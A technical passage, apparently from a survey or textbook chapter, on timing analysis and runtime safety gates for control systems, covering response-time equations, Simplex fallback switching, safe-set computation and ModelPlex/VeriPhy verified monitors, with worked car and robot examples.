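Like the matrix program above, a fixed-size neural network performs the same multiplications for every input. The number of multiplications can vary with the input if the network can stop early or produce output of variable length.

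An iterative solver repeats a calculation until it finds the best action, and the number of repetitions depends on the state. For one common family of solvers, the worst-case number of repetitions grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) gives a method for calculating the exact worst-case time for some of these solvers. Reachability analysis calculates every state that the plant could enter. If it shortens its time step whenever the error grows too large, some starting states need many more steps than others.

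An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, such as a disturbance that would make the proposed action unsafe. The search can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A general proof search may never end if no proof exists. Stopping any of these methods after a fixed number of steps makes the time easier to bound, but may leave the gate without an answer.

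### From execution time to response time

Proving that a check meets its deadline requires knowing its *response time*, which runs from when the check is ready to start until it finishes. Even an exact worst-case execution time is not enough, because the check may also have to wait while the processor does other work. The reaction interval should therefore include the response time, not just the execution time.

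Real-time operating systems usually give each task a fixed priority, and a task with higher priority interrupts one with lower priority. Let $C_i$ be the worst-case execution time of the check, and let each higher-priority task $j$ need up to $C_j$ every $T_j$. The worst-case response time $R_i$, which is different from the reaction interval $R$, is the smallest solution of

$$R_i = C_i + \sum_j \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j.$$

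The value in brackets is rounded up and gives the largest number of times task $j$ can start while the check is waiting or running. The equation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the check finishes before its next start.

Take a 2 ms check on a processor that also runs a task of 1 ms every 4 ms and another of 3 ms every 10 ms, both with higher priority. $R_i$ appears on both sides, so engineers start with $R_i = 2$ and substitute repeatedly:

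$$2 + 1 + 3 = 6, \qquad 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, \qquad 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.$$

If all three tasks become ready together, the check finishes after 7 ms. The other two tasks occupy the first 4 ms, the short task runs again until 5 ms, and the check runs for the remaining 2 ms. A small change in execution time can shift the finish time much more. A 4 ms check would finish after 10 ms, but a 5 ms check would finish after 15 ms, because both of the other tasks would interrupt it again.

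The equation is valid because the worst case occurs when all the tasks become ready together. According to *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* (2025), many such classical results do not carry over directly to probabilistic execution times. Engineers therefore cannot put a statistical bound for each task into the equation and expect the same guarantee.

*Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports execution and response times measured on a control computer for an experimental fusion reactor. A neural network had to run once every millisecond. On an otherwise idle core, it took at most 335 µs. When four other programs kept the core busy under ordinary scheduling, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines and its median response time was 5.3 seconds. If the five programs shared the core equally, the network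 received a fifth of it but needed about a third, so its backlog kept growing. With real-time priority, the network missed no deadlines, and its slowest response took 343 µs.

### Neural networks on graphics processors

Large neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. *MultiVic* (2025) describes GPU timing as unpredictable because of how GPUs execute programs and because those programs compete for shared memory. It proposes a multi-core processor designed to perform neural-network calculations with predictable timing.

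In some systems, much of the variation in running time comes from the CPU that sends work to the GPU. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) timed an image classifier while unrelated programs used the computer's disk and memory. The median time was 0.832 ms, but the slowest run took 97.99 ms longer than the fastest. The program that launched the classifier had a CPU core to itself, but it still had to call the GPU's driver software, which has no timing guarantee.

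When Sinha and colleagues moved the whole loop onto the GPU, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs shrank to 9–86 µs for the five classifiers they tested. Their method requires a fixed clock speed and does not control competition for the GPU's cache and memory bandwidth. The results are measurements, so they do not establish a worst case.

Small networks may not need a GPU. In the fusion experiments, a network with 3,000 parameters responded within 3.6 µs in 99 percent of cycles on one ordinary core, compared with 28 µs on a GPU. When Chen and colleagues added two large networks to a group of smaller ones sharing the GPU, 8.8 percent of the runs due every millisecond missed their deadlines. Priorities did not help, because the GPU does not interrupt a calculation it has already started.

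Reducing the load on the GPU could also make it slower. After Chen and colleagues moved the fastest-running networks to an ordinary core, one of the large networks missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines. It had missed none when all the networks shared the GPU. Most of the misses occurred when the GPU, now less busy, had lowered its clock speed. Timing a learned check on its own can therefore be misleading, so engineers need to test it alongside everything else that will run on the same hardware.

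### Keeping the gate running when the operating system fails

Response-time analysis assumes that the operating system starts each task and lets it finish. The gate's inductive safety proof requires a safe decision in every control period, so the guarantee no longer holds if a crash stops both the gate and the fallback. For example, a car whose last command was to accelerate may keep accelerating.

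The original Simplex design combines an untrusted controller with a verified fallback and a gate that chooses between them. It protects the plant from faults in the untrusted controller but not in the operating system. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) address this weakness in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*. They observe that many embedded computers can restart completely in a very short time. If the computer can restart and complete the unfinished safety tasks before the deadline, the fault does not affect the plant.

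In each period, the fallback runs first and stores its command for the actuators. The untrusted controller then proposes an action, and the gate runs last, replacing the stored command only if the proposal is safe. If the untrusted controller or the gate stops, the fallback's command remains in place, so safety depends on the fallback finishing on time.

A *watchdog*, a hardware timer that restarts the computer when it runs out, enforces this. The fallback records each completion in memory that survives a restart. When the fallback should have finished, a monitoring program checks for the record and resets the timer only if it finds one. If a crash also stops the monitoring program, the timer still runs out. The computer then reloads all its software from read-only memory, uses an external clock and the stored records to identify the unfinished tasks, and runs them again.

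Designers have to reserve processor time for this repetition. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, one task needs 1 unit of processor time in every 3, a second needs 2 in every 8, and a third needs 4 in every 22. Without a fault, the third task finishes at time 12. If the computer restarts just before time 10, all three tasks lose their partial work and the third misses its deadline at 22, even if the restart takes no time.

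The guarantee covers operating-system faults that stop the fallback from sending commands, but not faults that change its commands or the sensor readings. It also requires that faults not occur too close together. If the operating system could corrupt a command, designers would need stronger isolation, for example by running the gate and fallback on a separate processor with sole access to the actuators.

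## Switching to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set

The Simplex architecture, which Abdi and colleagues extended with restarts, is a common way to use a recoverable set computed offline. It was originally meant to let engineers change control software safely while the plant was running, as Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*. Lui Sha described the architecture again in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) argues that it applies well beyond control and can combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

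For example, a program can sort a list with a fast, complicated routine, check the result, and, if it is wrong, sort the list again with a slow routine that has been proved correct. A controller cannot undo an action in this way, so its gate needs a set, determined in advance, of the states from which the fallback can recover.

In many Simplex designs, the fallback is a linear feedback controller, whose command is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) use one because it keeps the plant stable over a large region. The untrusted controller can have any design, as long as the state stays inside that region.

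### The rules for switching

Suppose a function $h(x)$ is zero or more in the recoverable set and negative outside it. For the car, $h = 2bs - v^2$. If the gate receives each proposed action, it can predict the next state and switch to the fallback when $h$ would be negative there. If it receives only the current state, it has to switch while $h$ is still large enough to stay at or above zero through one period of the worst possible action.

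Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, set this margin to the fastest possible fall in $h$ at the current state, multiplied by the control period. For the car at 20 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², brakes that deliver 5 m/s² and a period of 0.1 s, the margin is

$$2v(A+b)\,T = 2 \cdot 20 \cdot 7 \cdot 0.1 = 28.$$

This is slightly too small, because the car speeds up during the period and $h$ falls by 28.14. The difference is only 1.4 cm of road, but a strict proof has to use the fastest fall anywhere in the period. With the correct margin, the gate switches at 42.8 m, as the stopping formula requires. A gate that takes the proposal as input can switch later, and at 42 m it still lets the car hold its speed for one more period.

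The gate also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the state is inside the boundary again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out actuators and jolt passengers. They call a gate *latched* if it keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. Mehmood and colleagues return control only when $h$ exceeds several times the one-period margin. With a factor of five, the car at 20 m/s would have to be 54 m from the obstacle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, instead require that the fallback run for a minimum time, called a *dwell time*, and that the predicted state be inside the safe region.

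A mistake in the return rule usually reduces performance rather than safety, because the gate checks the untrusted controller again in the next period. But one cannot tell from a recoverable set how long the fallback will stay in control. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup designs for setting no real-time deadline by which the plant must be back on course.

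### Ellipsoids for linear plants

If the plant is linear and the fallback uses linear feedback, the two together obey $\dot{x} = Ax$ for some fixed matrix $A$. Designers look for a symmetric matrix $P$ such that $V(x) = x^TPx$ is positive everywhere except at zero and falls along every path. Its rate of change is

$$\dot{V} = x^T(A^TP + PA)\,x,$$

so $V$ always falls if $A^TP + PA$ is negative definite, meaning that the expression is negative for every $x$ other than zero. A state that starts in the ellipsoid $x^TPx \le c$ can then never leave it.

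The condition on $P$ is a *linear matrix inequality* because the unknown entries of $P$ appear in it only linearly. Its solutions form a convex set, which solvers can search efficiently even for plants with many variables. Designers then choose the largest $c$ for which the whole ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the fallback's commands stay within what the actuators can deliver.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a position $x_1$ and a velocity $x_2$, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies an acceleration of $-x_1 - x_2$. For

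$$V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2,$$

the rate of change works out at $-0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at zero. The ellipse $V \le 1$ fits inside the limits and covers 69 percent of the permitted square. At its edge, however, the fallback asks for an acceleration of up to 1.27. If the actuator can deliver only 1, the equation for $\dot{V}$ is wrong there. Reducing $c$ to 0.62 repairs the proof, but leaves an ellipse that covers only 43 percent of the square.

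A disturbance shrinks the set further or limits what the proof covers. Suppose an unknown acceleration $d$ also acts on the plant, adding $(0.2x_1 + 2.2x_2)\,d$ to the rate of change of $V$. The value of $V$ still falls at every point on the edge of the smaller ellipse as long as $|d|$ stays below about 0.29. A stronger disturbance could push the state out of the ellipse.

*Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) gives a linear matrix inequality whose solution provides both the ellipsoid and the fallback's feedback law, accounting for disturbances. It extends the method to nonlinear plants by treating the nonlinear terms as an additional bounded disturbance. The numerical test used a quadrotor with six degrees of freedom, which normally means twelve state variables. A symmetric matrix for twelve variables has 78 separate entries, and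 the online check takes fewer than 200 multiplications.

Ellipsoids require little computation because their shape is restricted. The true recoverable set of a nonlinear plant may be lopsided or dented, and an ellipsoid that fits inside it can leave out much of the set. Polynomial functions allow more shapes, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the offline computation needed to find them as moderate to high. Yang, Islam and colleagues find recoverable regions for plants that mix continuous motion with discrete mode changes by using barrier certificates, which prove that no path crosses from one region to another.

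### Grids for nonlinear plants

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* places no restriction on the set's shape. Designers lay a grid over the state space and let $\ell(x)$ be the margin from failure at state $x$, which for the car is the distance $s$. They start with $V_0 = \ell$ and repeatedly update every grid point:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_k(f(x,u,d))\right\}.$$

The inner part finds the action with the best result under the worst disturbance. After $k$ updates, $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin over the next $k$ steps, starting from $x$, under the best control and the worst disturbance. Once updates stop changing the table, the states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest recoverable set, apart from grid error. In continuous time, the update becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, for which the method is named.

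For the car, the table converges to $s - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left once the car has stopped. The computation also supplies the fallback, because in each state the gate can apply the action that achieved the maximum.

With 100 grid points per variable and four bytes per cell, a table for three state variables has $10^6$ cells and takes up 4 MB, while a table for six has $10^{12}$ cells and takes up 4 TB. Storing only whether each cell is safe reduces the larger table to 125 GB but discards the margin. Computing time also grows with the number of cells. If designers try every combination of five actions and five disturbances in each cell, one update of the six-variable table takes 25 trillion predictions.

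The online test remains short. A predicted state usually falls between grid points, so the gate interpolates between the values at the surrounding points, 8 in three dimensions and 64 in six. The true margin may be lower than the interpolated value, so a strict guarantee requires the gate to subtract a bound on this error.

Designers can sometimes avoid a large table by splitting the problem into smaller ones. In the design by Mehmood and colleagues, each robot in a group runs its own Simplex gate and considers its neighbours in pairs. For ten robots with four variables each, a joint set would have 40 dimensions, while a set for one pair has eight. Each robot in a pair takes responsibility for half of the safety condition, so the two do not have to agree on their actions. This rule is stricter than a joint one, and each robot must be able to find a single action that satisfies the conditions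 for all its neighbours.

#### The ACAS X table

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise aircraft on how to avoid mid-air collisions. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, solved it offline and stored the results in a table. The table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, contains a score for each of five advisories, such as a strong left turn. It covers seven variables, including the distance between the aircraft and their speeds, and is about 2 GB.

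At four bytes per score, 2 GB holds about 100 million states, or an average of 14 values per variable. With 100 values per variable, the table would have $10^{14}$ states. Even 2 GB is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained small neural networks to replace the table and later tried to verify them. ACAS Xu shows how much memory a precomputed decision rule can need, but it does not give a worst-case guarantee. Its scores are expected costs under a probabilistic model, so a good score does not prove that a state is recoverable.

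### A fixed manoeuvre with no stored set

Auto GCAS, the collision-avoidance system that rescued the F-16 pilot in 2016, has a single fallback manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. Engineers verified this manoeuvre in advance. The system predicts the aircraft's path under the manoeuvre, compares that path with a terrain map plus safety buffers, and takes over if the two intersect. It does not store the recoverable set, which would need to include the terrain under every possible flight path.

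Auto GCAS is latched, meaning it holds the recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. To decide how late it should act, engineers used a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the results led engineers to count an intervention as nuisance-free if it starts when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground.

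Hobbs and colleagues rank "do no harm" first among Auto GCAS's requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds and after a failure in a subsystem it depends on. Pilots can also turn it off, and in a study of its development one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. A conservative gate can therefore reduce safety as well as performance if the people on board can disable it.

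The 2016 rescue came less than two years after the system entered service. Hobbs and colleagues put its reliability at 98 percent and report that test pilots trusted it more once they knew this figure. That reliability is useful when pilots normally avoid the ground themselves, but it is much weaker than a proof's guarantee. If a hostile controller flew at the ground in every period, a fallback that failed 2 percent of the time would soon let the aircraft crash.

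### A safe set assembled for the current context

A set that is safe in every context must allow for the worst one, so it is small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce this conservatism by computing many sets offline and combining the relevant ones online. The controlled system is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path along a pavement. Its state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The context is the path's curvature, which the robot can measure in advance.

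The fallback steers towards a point a short distance ahead on the path. Offline, Jäger and colleagues first look for an ellipsoid in which this fallback works for every curvature in the permitted range. They use *contraction analysis* to show that neighbouring trajectories move closer together over time. A program generates a candidate matrix $P$, searches for the largest usable $c$ and checks the contraction condition with *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values. If a range is too wide to give a conclusive result, the program halves it and repeats the check.

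The program builds a larger safe set from states that lead to the ellipsoid. It divides the curvatures into narrow bins, for example from 0.85 to 0.95 per metre, and calculates every path that the robot could take from a given cell of states over 3.5 seconds. It describes the possible states with *Taylor models*, which combine a polynomial with a small interval for the remaining error. The polynomial can follow the set's curved shape, which avoids much of the excess that would accumulate from enclosing the states in a box at each step. If every path stays within 1 m and reaches the ellipsoid, the cell is safe for that bin. Otherwise the program splits the cell, down to a fixed limit. It also records the longest time that any safe cell needs to reach the ellipsoid.

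This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. Jäger and colleagues tried 24 versions and kept two, with target speeds of 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s. The slower version had 752 cells that were safe at every curvature, and the faster one had 664.

At run time, the gate estimates the range of curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery. It accepts a predicted state only if the state lies in the safe set of every curvature bin in that range. On a gentle curve, the gate doesn't check the bins for sharp bends, so the set of states it accepts is at least as large as one that covers every curvature. When the gate rejects a proposal, it switches to the fallback it last found safe, and returns control once the robot is in the ellipsoid.

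The argument has a gap when the path's curvature changes during a recovery. Each stored proof assumes the curvature stays in one bin throughout. Jäger and colleagues claim that a state in the safe sets of two bins is also safe if the curvature changes from one bin to the other, but this does not follow. While recovering on the first curve, the robot may leave the second set before the path changes. Their simulations suggest the gap may not matter for this robot. In 4,000 runs on random paths, with the untrusted controller's steering reversed for three seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m.

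#### The decision module's running time

On the real robot, the gate's decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a control period of 50 ms. The worst case is the longest time measured over 81,749 decisions, not a proved bound. Even if those decisions were a random sample of real operation, the sample would be too small to rule out statistically a slower decision about every 23 minutes. Jäger and colleagues say a formal timing analysis is needed because the maximum is almost 150 times the average.

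Such an analysis should be feasible. The gate tests a limited number of stored cells and does not search or iterate until it finds an answer, so a static tool could bound its loops on a simpler processor than the robot's desktop-class chip. The 4.13 ms delay hardly matters here, because the robot moves only 6 mm in that time at 1.5 m/s.

#### Results on the real robot

The offline model assumes that the robot carries out speed and steering commands exactly and immediately. It includes a range of curvatures but no disturbance term for wheel slip or slow motors. In simulations that used this model, predicting one control period ahead was enough. On the real robot it was not, and Jäger and colleagues made the gate predict further ahead to gain a margin. The largest deviations over all the circular test tracks were:

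| Prediction time | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

Only the longest prediction kept every run within the 1 m limit. The margin therefore comes from experiments on one robot, and the proof does not cover it. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the offline model, which would replace the tuned margin with a proved one. The added state variables would increase the number of cells.

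In another test, the untrusted controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The gate predicted 0.6 s ahead and intervened about once per run. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs, although so few runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

### One fallback or several

If a gate can choose among several fallbacks, the set of recoverable states is the union of the fallbacks' safe sets. The inductive proof still works, provided the gate stores which fallback it has found safe for the current state. Safe sets for different contexts, such as different path curvatures, must be intersected instead, because the gate cannot choose the context.

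A gate that can swerve as well as brake can sometimes intervene later than one that can only brake. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop. If the next lane is free and the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it moves 2 m to the side in 0.9 s and travels only 18 m forward, not counting the room it needs to straighten up. Below about 9 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving, so the option to swerve allows later intervention only above that speed. The gate must also be able to detect whether the next lane is free.

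Jäger and colleagues compared one fallback with two in simulation, with 1,000 runs for each case:

| Fallback | Mean deviation at takeover | Mean recovery time | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s version | 0.406 m | 2.82 s | 0.982 m |
| 1.5 m/s version | 0.392 m | 2.34 s | 0.964 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 2.46 s | 0.967 m |

With both fallbacks, the gate let the untrusted controller drift 12 percent further than with the faster fallback alone. The slower fallback could start the recovery from a wider set of states, and the gate switched to the faster one when the robot reached a state from which the faster one could recover. The gate switches only to a fallback with a shorter maximum recovery time, which limits the number of switches in one recovery.

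Combining the fallbacks has a modest advantage, but it was less reliable on the real robot. With a prediction time of 0.5 s, the robot stayed within the limit in every test when it used either fallback alone, but violated it three times when it used both. The violations occurred when the gate switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Every switch between fallbacks relies on the model's prediction that the state is inside the new set, so there are more points at which a model error can cause harm.

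Memory and checking time grow only in proportion to the number of fallbacks, so designers of nonlinear plants can cover the state space with many ellipsoids, each calculated around a different operating point with its own feedback law. Aircraft designers use several manoeuvres for the same reason. Hobbs and colleagues mention a system for avoiding other aircraft that considers nine, and say that a popular rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre remains and then fly it.

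### What weakens the guarantee

A Simplex gate guarantees safety for all time if its stored set is computed correctly and the gate and fallback run on time. The guarantee covers every disturbance within the assumed bounds and anything the untrusted controller does. Errors that make the stored set too small only cause unnecessary interventions. Designers can reduce these interventions by extending the set online with reachability calculations, or by checking a new recovery plan from an unverified planner in each period, but the check then takes longer.

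If the plant changes, the stored set can become too large to be safe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex was built to tolerate software faults and may not work after a physical failure, because the failure changes the plant's dynamics. If the car loses half its braking force, it needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the gate will let it continue until it is about 40 m away. Designers can store a separate set for each failure they expect, but the gate then has to detect the failure before the car leaves the smaller set.

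A wrong disturbance bound has the same effect without any failure. In the ellipse example, the proof holds for disturbances up to 0.29. If the true limit is 0.4, the state may leave the ellipse even though the fallback is acting as designed. A gate can look for such errors by comparing each measured state with its prediction, but the plant may already be outside the set by the time it detects one.

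The safe set also protects only against the kinds of accident its designers specified. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of fuel. A Simplex gate that checked for collisions and road departures detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44 percent of the runs, the same share as with no gate.

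## Runtime monitors derived from an offline proof

A Simplex gate with a stored safe set protects the plant only while the plant behaves as the model predicts. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for checking during operation whether the plant does so. Engineers first prove offline that a model of the controller and the plant is safe. A theorem prover then turns the model into an arithmetic formula over the previous and current states. When the measured values satisfy the formula, the safety theorem applies to what the real machine has just done.

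### Turning the proof into a formula

ModelPlex starts from a *hybrid program*, a short program that mixes assignments with differential equations. Let $D(v)$ be the distance that the stopping formula requires when the only delay is the control period $T$. A program for the car could then be

$$\text{ctrl} \equiv \bigl((a := *;\ ?(-b \le a \le A \wedge s \ge D(v)))\ \cup\ a := -b\bigr);\ t := 0$$

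$$\text{plant} \equiv \{s' = -v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ v \ge 0 \wedge t \le T\}$$

The statement $a := *$ sets $a$ to an arbitrary acceleration, the test after the question mark discards values that violate the condition, and $\cup$ is a choice between two branches. The model controller may therefore choose any acceleration up to $A$ if the obstacle is far enough away, and it may always brake fully. The clock $t$ in the plant ensures that the controller runs again within time $T$.

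The safety theorem is

$$v^2 \le 2bs\ \rightarrow\ [(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^*]\ s \ge 0.$$

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of $\alpha$. The invariant in the proof is again $v^2 \le 2bs$. Because the model does not prescribe a specific acceleration, one proof covers every controller that makes only permitted choices, including a neural network.

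To apply the theorem to the real car, the gate has to establish that the car's last step was one of the model's runs. The logic has a second operator for this. $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that at least one run of $\alpha$ ends in a state where $P$ holds. If $x$ stands for the old values of all the variables and $x^+$ for the new ones, the formula

$$\langle \text{ctrl};\text{plant}\rangle\,(x = x^+)$$

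is true exactly when the model can get from the old values to the new ones. Every run of the model preserves the invariant, so if the invariant held before the step and the formula is true, the invariant still holds. If the formula is false, the step may have been harmless, but the proof does not cover it.

The gate cannot evaluate this formula directly, because it contains a program and a differential equation. The theorem prover KeYmaera X removes them offline, one operator at a time, and proves that each replacement is correct. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor in this way:

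| Monitor | When it runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the action | The proved model permits this decision |
| Prediction monitor | Before the action | The invariant will still hold after any disturbance within a stated bound |
| Plant monitor | After the action | The plant moved in a way the model allows |

### The controller monitor for the car

The controller monitor uses only the ctrl half of the program. A choice between two branches becomes an "or", since one successful run of either branch is enough. A test becomes an "and". The arbitrary assignment $a := *$ becomes "there is an acceleration such that", but this acceleration has to equal the proposed one, $a^+$, so the prover inserts $a^+$ and drops the quantifier. The result is

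$$\bigl(s \ge D(v) \wedge -b \le a^+ \le A\bigr)\ \vee\ a^+ = -b,$$

together with conditions that the controller has reset the clock and has not altered the measured distance or speed.

With $A = 2$ m/s², $b = 5$ m/s² and $T = 0.1$ s, the required distance is

$$D(v) = (0.1v + 0.14)\,v + 0.014,$$

which is 42.8 m at 20 m/s. The gate therefore needs two multiplications, two additions and four comparisons, plus the simple conditions on the clock and measurements. It performs no proof search.

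The monitor accepts exactly the decisions the model permits, so it is as conservative as the stopping formula and rejects holding speed at 42 m. Engineers who want the gate to intervene later can prove a model whose test depends on the proposed acceleration and derive a new monitor from it. If they make the test too permissive, the offline proof fails.

### The plant and prediction monitors

For the plant monitor, the prover can replace the car's differential equation with its solution. If $t^+$ is the time since the last decision, the new measurements should satisfy

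$$v^+ = v + at^+, \qquad s^+ = s - vt^+ - \tfrac{1}{2}a(t^+)^2.$$

Real measurements almost never satisfy such equations exactly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, show how to check only the facts about the motion that the safety proof uses. A car that is still moving passes if the new speed is no higher than predicted and the new distance is no shorter, so a car that slows down faster than expected passes. The technique also works for plants whose equations have no closed-form solution, provided the safety proof identifies regions that the plant cannot leave.

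The prediction monitor adds a condition to the controller monitor. If $\text{plant}_\delta$ is the plant with a disturbance of up to $\delta$, and $J$ is the invariant, the monitor is

$$\langle\text{ctrl}\rangle\,\bigl(x = x^+ \wedge [\text{plant}_\delta]\,J\bigr).$$

The gate then accepts a decision only if every possible outcome satisfies the invariant. Suppose the proposed decision is to hold 20 m/s, but the car's real acceleration may differ from the command by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the car reaches 20.1 m/s after one period and has travelled 2.005 m. It needs another 40.4 m to stop, so the gate requires 42.4 m, compared with 42 m without the disturbance. This example assumes a model whose test depends on the proposed acceleration.

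The extra 40 cm covers a disturbance that lasts one period, such as a gust of wind. If the disturbance also weakens the brakes, the invariant is wrong, and engineers have to prove a new one for a deceleration of 4 m/s². The car then needs 52.5 m.

### Alarms that come too late

If a decision fails the controller monitor, the gate discards it before it reaches the actuators and substitutes the fallback's decision. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant then still holds after the plant has moved. If the plant monitor's check fails, however, the gate can detect the deviation only after it has happened. The obvious objection to ModelPlex is that the guarantee has already lapsed by then.

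In the earlier wet-road example, the car starts full braking at 40 m with weaker brakes than the model assumes. A tenth of a second later its speed should be 19.5 m/s, but the sensors measure 19.6 m/s, and the plant monitor's check fails. By then the car has 38 m left and needs 48 m to stop. If the car had not braked earlier on this road, no monitor of its motion could have detected the weak brakes sooner.

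Mitsch and Platzer reply that the plant monitor detects a deviation at the earliest possible sample, and they prove a theorem about recovering from it. But the theorem starts the fallback from the last state that passed the monitor, and assumes that the plant follows the model from there. A real plant has already left that state when the monitor raises an alarm. The reply holds only if the gate has kept enough margin to absorb the deviation, which the prediction monitor is meant to ensure, and if the fallback still works on the plant as it now behaves.

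Both conditions depend on a bound on how far the plant can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no safety guarantee is possible without such a bound. In that case, the fallback can only reduce the damage.

The alarm is more useful when it comes before the danger. If the car had briefly braked on the same wet road with 200 m clear ahead, the gate could have switched to a model with weaker brakes and kept the car safe. Plant monitors are therefore better at catching faults that show up during ordinary operation than faults in equipment used only in an emergency.

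### From real numbers to machine code

The proof is about real numbers, but computers round. At 20 m/s the car's $D(v)$ is 42.814 m. A computer that rounds to the nearest centimetre calculates 42.81 m, so it lets the car accelerate at a measured distance of 42.81 m, which is 4 mm too short. The proof does not cover that decision, even though the error is tiny.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes this gap by calculating with intervals. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. In the example, $D(v)$ lies between 42.81 and 42.82 m, so the comparison with 42.81 m is uncertain. The gate treats an uncertain result as a rejection and uses the fallback, which the proved model always permits. Each addition becomes two additions and each multiplication becomes up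 to four multiplications, so calculating the car's $D(v)$ takes at most eight multiplications and four additions, plus some comparisons.

VeriPhy then translates the gate into machine code with the CakeML compiler, which is proved to preserve a program's meaning. The complete program first checks that the initial state satisfies the theorem's assumptions. In each round it runs the untrusted controller, applies the controller monitor, sends the chosen command to the actuators, reads the sensors and applies the plant monitor. If the controller monitor fails, the program uses the fallback. If the plant monitor fails, the program signals an error, and the safety theorem does not cover what happens next.

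Bohrer and colleagues tried the result on a commodity ground robot that must not hit walls. The robot can choose any speed up to $V$ if the distance ahead is at least $\varepsilon V$, where $\varepsilon$ is the longest time between two decisions. Otherwise it has to stop. The controller monitor is

$$\bigl((d \ge \varepsilon V \wedge 0 \le v^+ \le V) \vee v^+ = 0\bigr) \wedge \varepsilon \ge 0 \wedge V \ge 0 \wedge t^+ = 0 \wedge d^+ = d.$$

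In the model, the robot can change its speed instantly. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that drives slowly relative to its braking power, but for the car at 20 m/s it would leave out the whole 40 m stopping distance, an error that verified compilation cannot correct.

Engineers still have to trust some of the software, including the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines in total), a small parser and the arithmetic solvers. They do not have to rely on KeYmaera X alone, because a second, verified program rechecks its proofs. VeriPhy also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot write to the gate's memory. The theorem assumes that the robot makes a new decision within $\varepsilon$, so engineers have to establish the response time separately.

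According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page on VeriPhy, later work replaced hybrid programs with hybrid games, which treat the controller and its environment as opposing players. The change made the generated programs more robust and extended the method to more kinds of models.

### When the sensors are imprecise

The monitors so far compare true states, but a gate has only sensor readings. Suppose a sensor's error is at most $\Delta$, so the true value $y$ is within $\Delta$ of the reading $\hat{y}$. Mitsch and Platzer change the plant monitor to test whether, under the model, some true value within $\Delta$ of the old reading could have led to a true value within $\Delta$ of the new one.

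The monitor needs to find only one plausible explanation at runtime because the offline proof covers all of them. The controller has to choose actions that are safe for every true value near the reading. If the car's distance sensor is accurate to 0.5 m and its speed sensor to 0.2 m/s, the controller has to assume that the obstacle is 0.5 m closer and the car 0.2 m/s faster than measured. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, it may accelerate only if the measured distance is at least 44.1 m, compared with 42.8 m if the sensors were exact. The theorem is slightly stricter and also requires every true value near the next reading to be safe.

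The phrase "there is a true value such that" would require a search at run time. A procedure called *quantifier elimination* replaces it offline with an equivalent condition on the readings. If the model says that $y$ is constant, for example, a suitable true value exists exactly when

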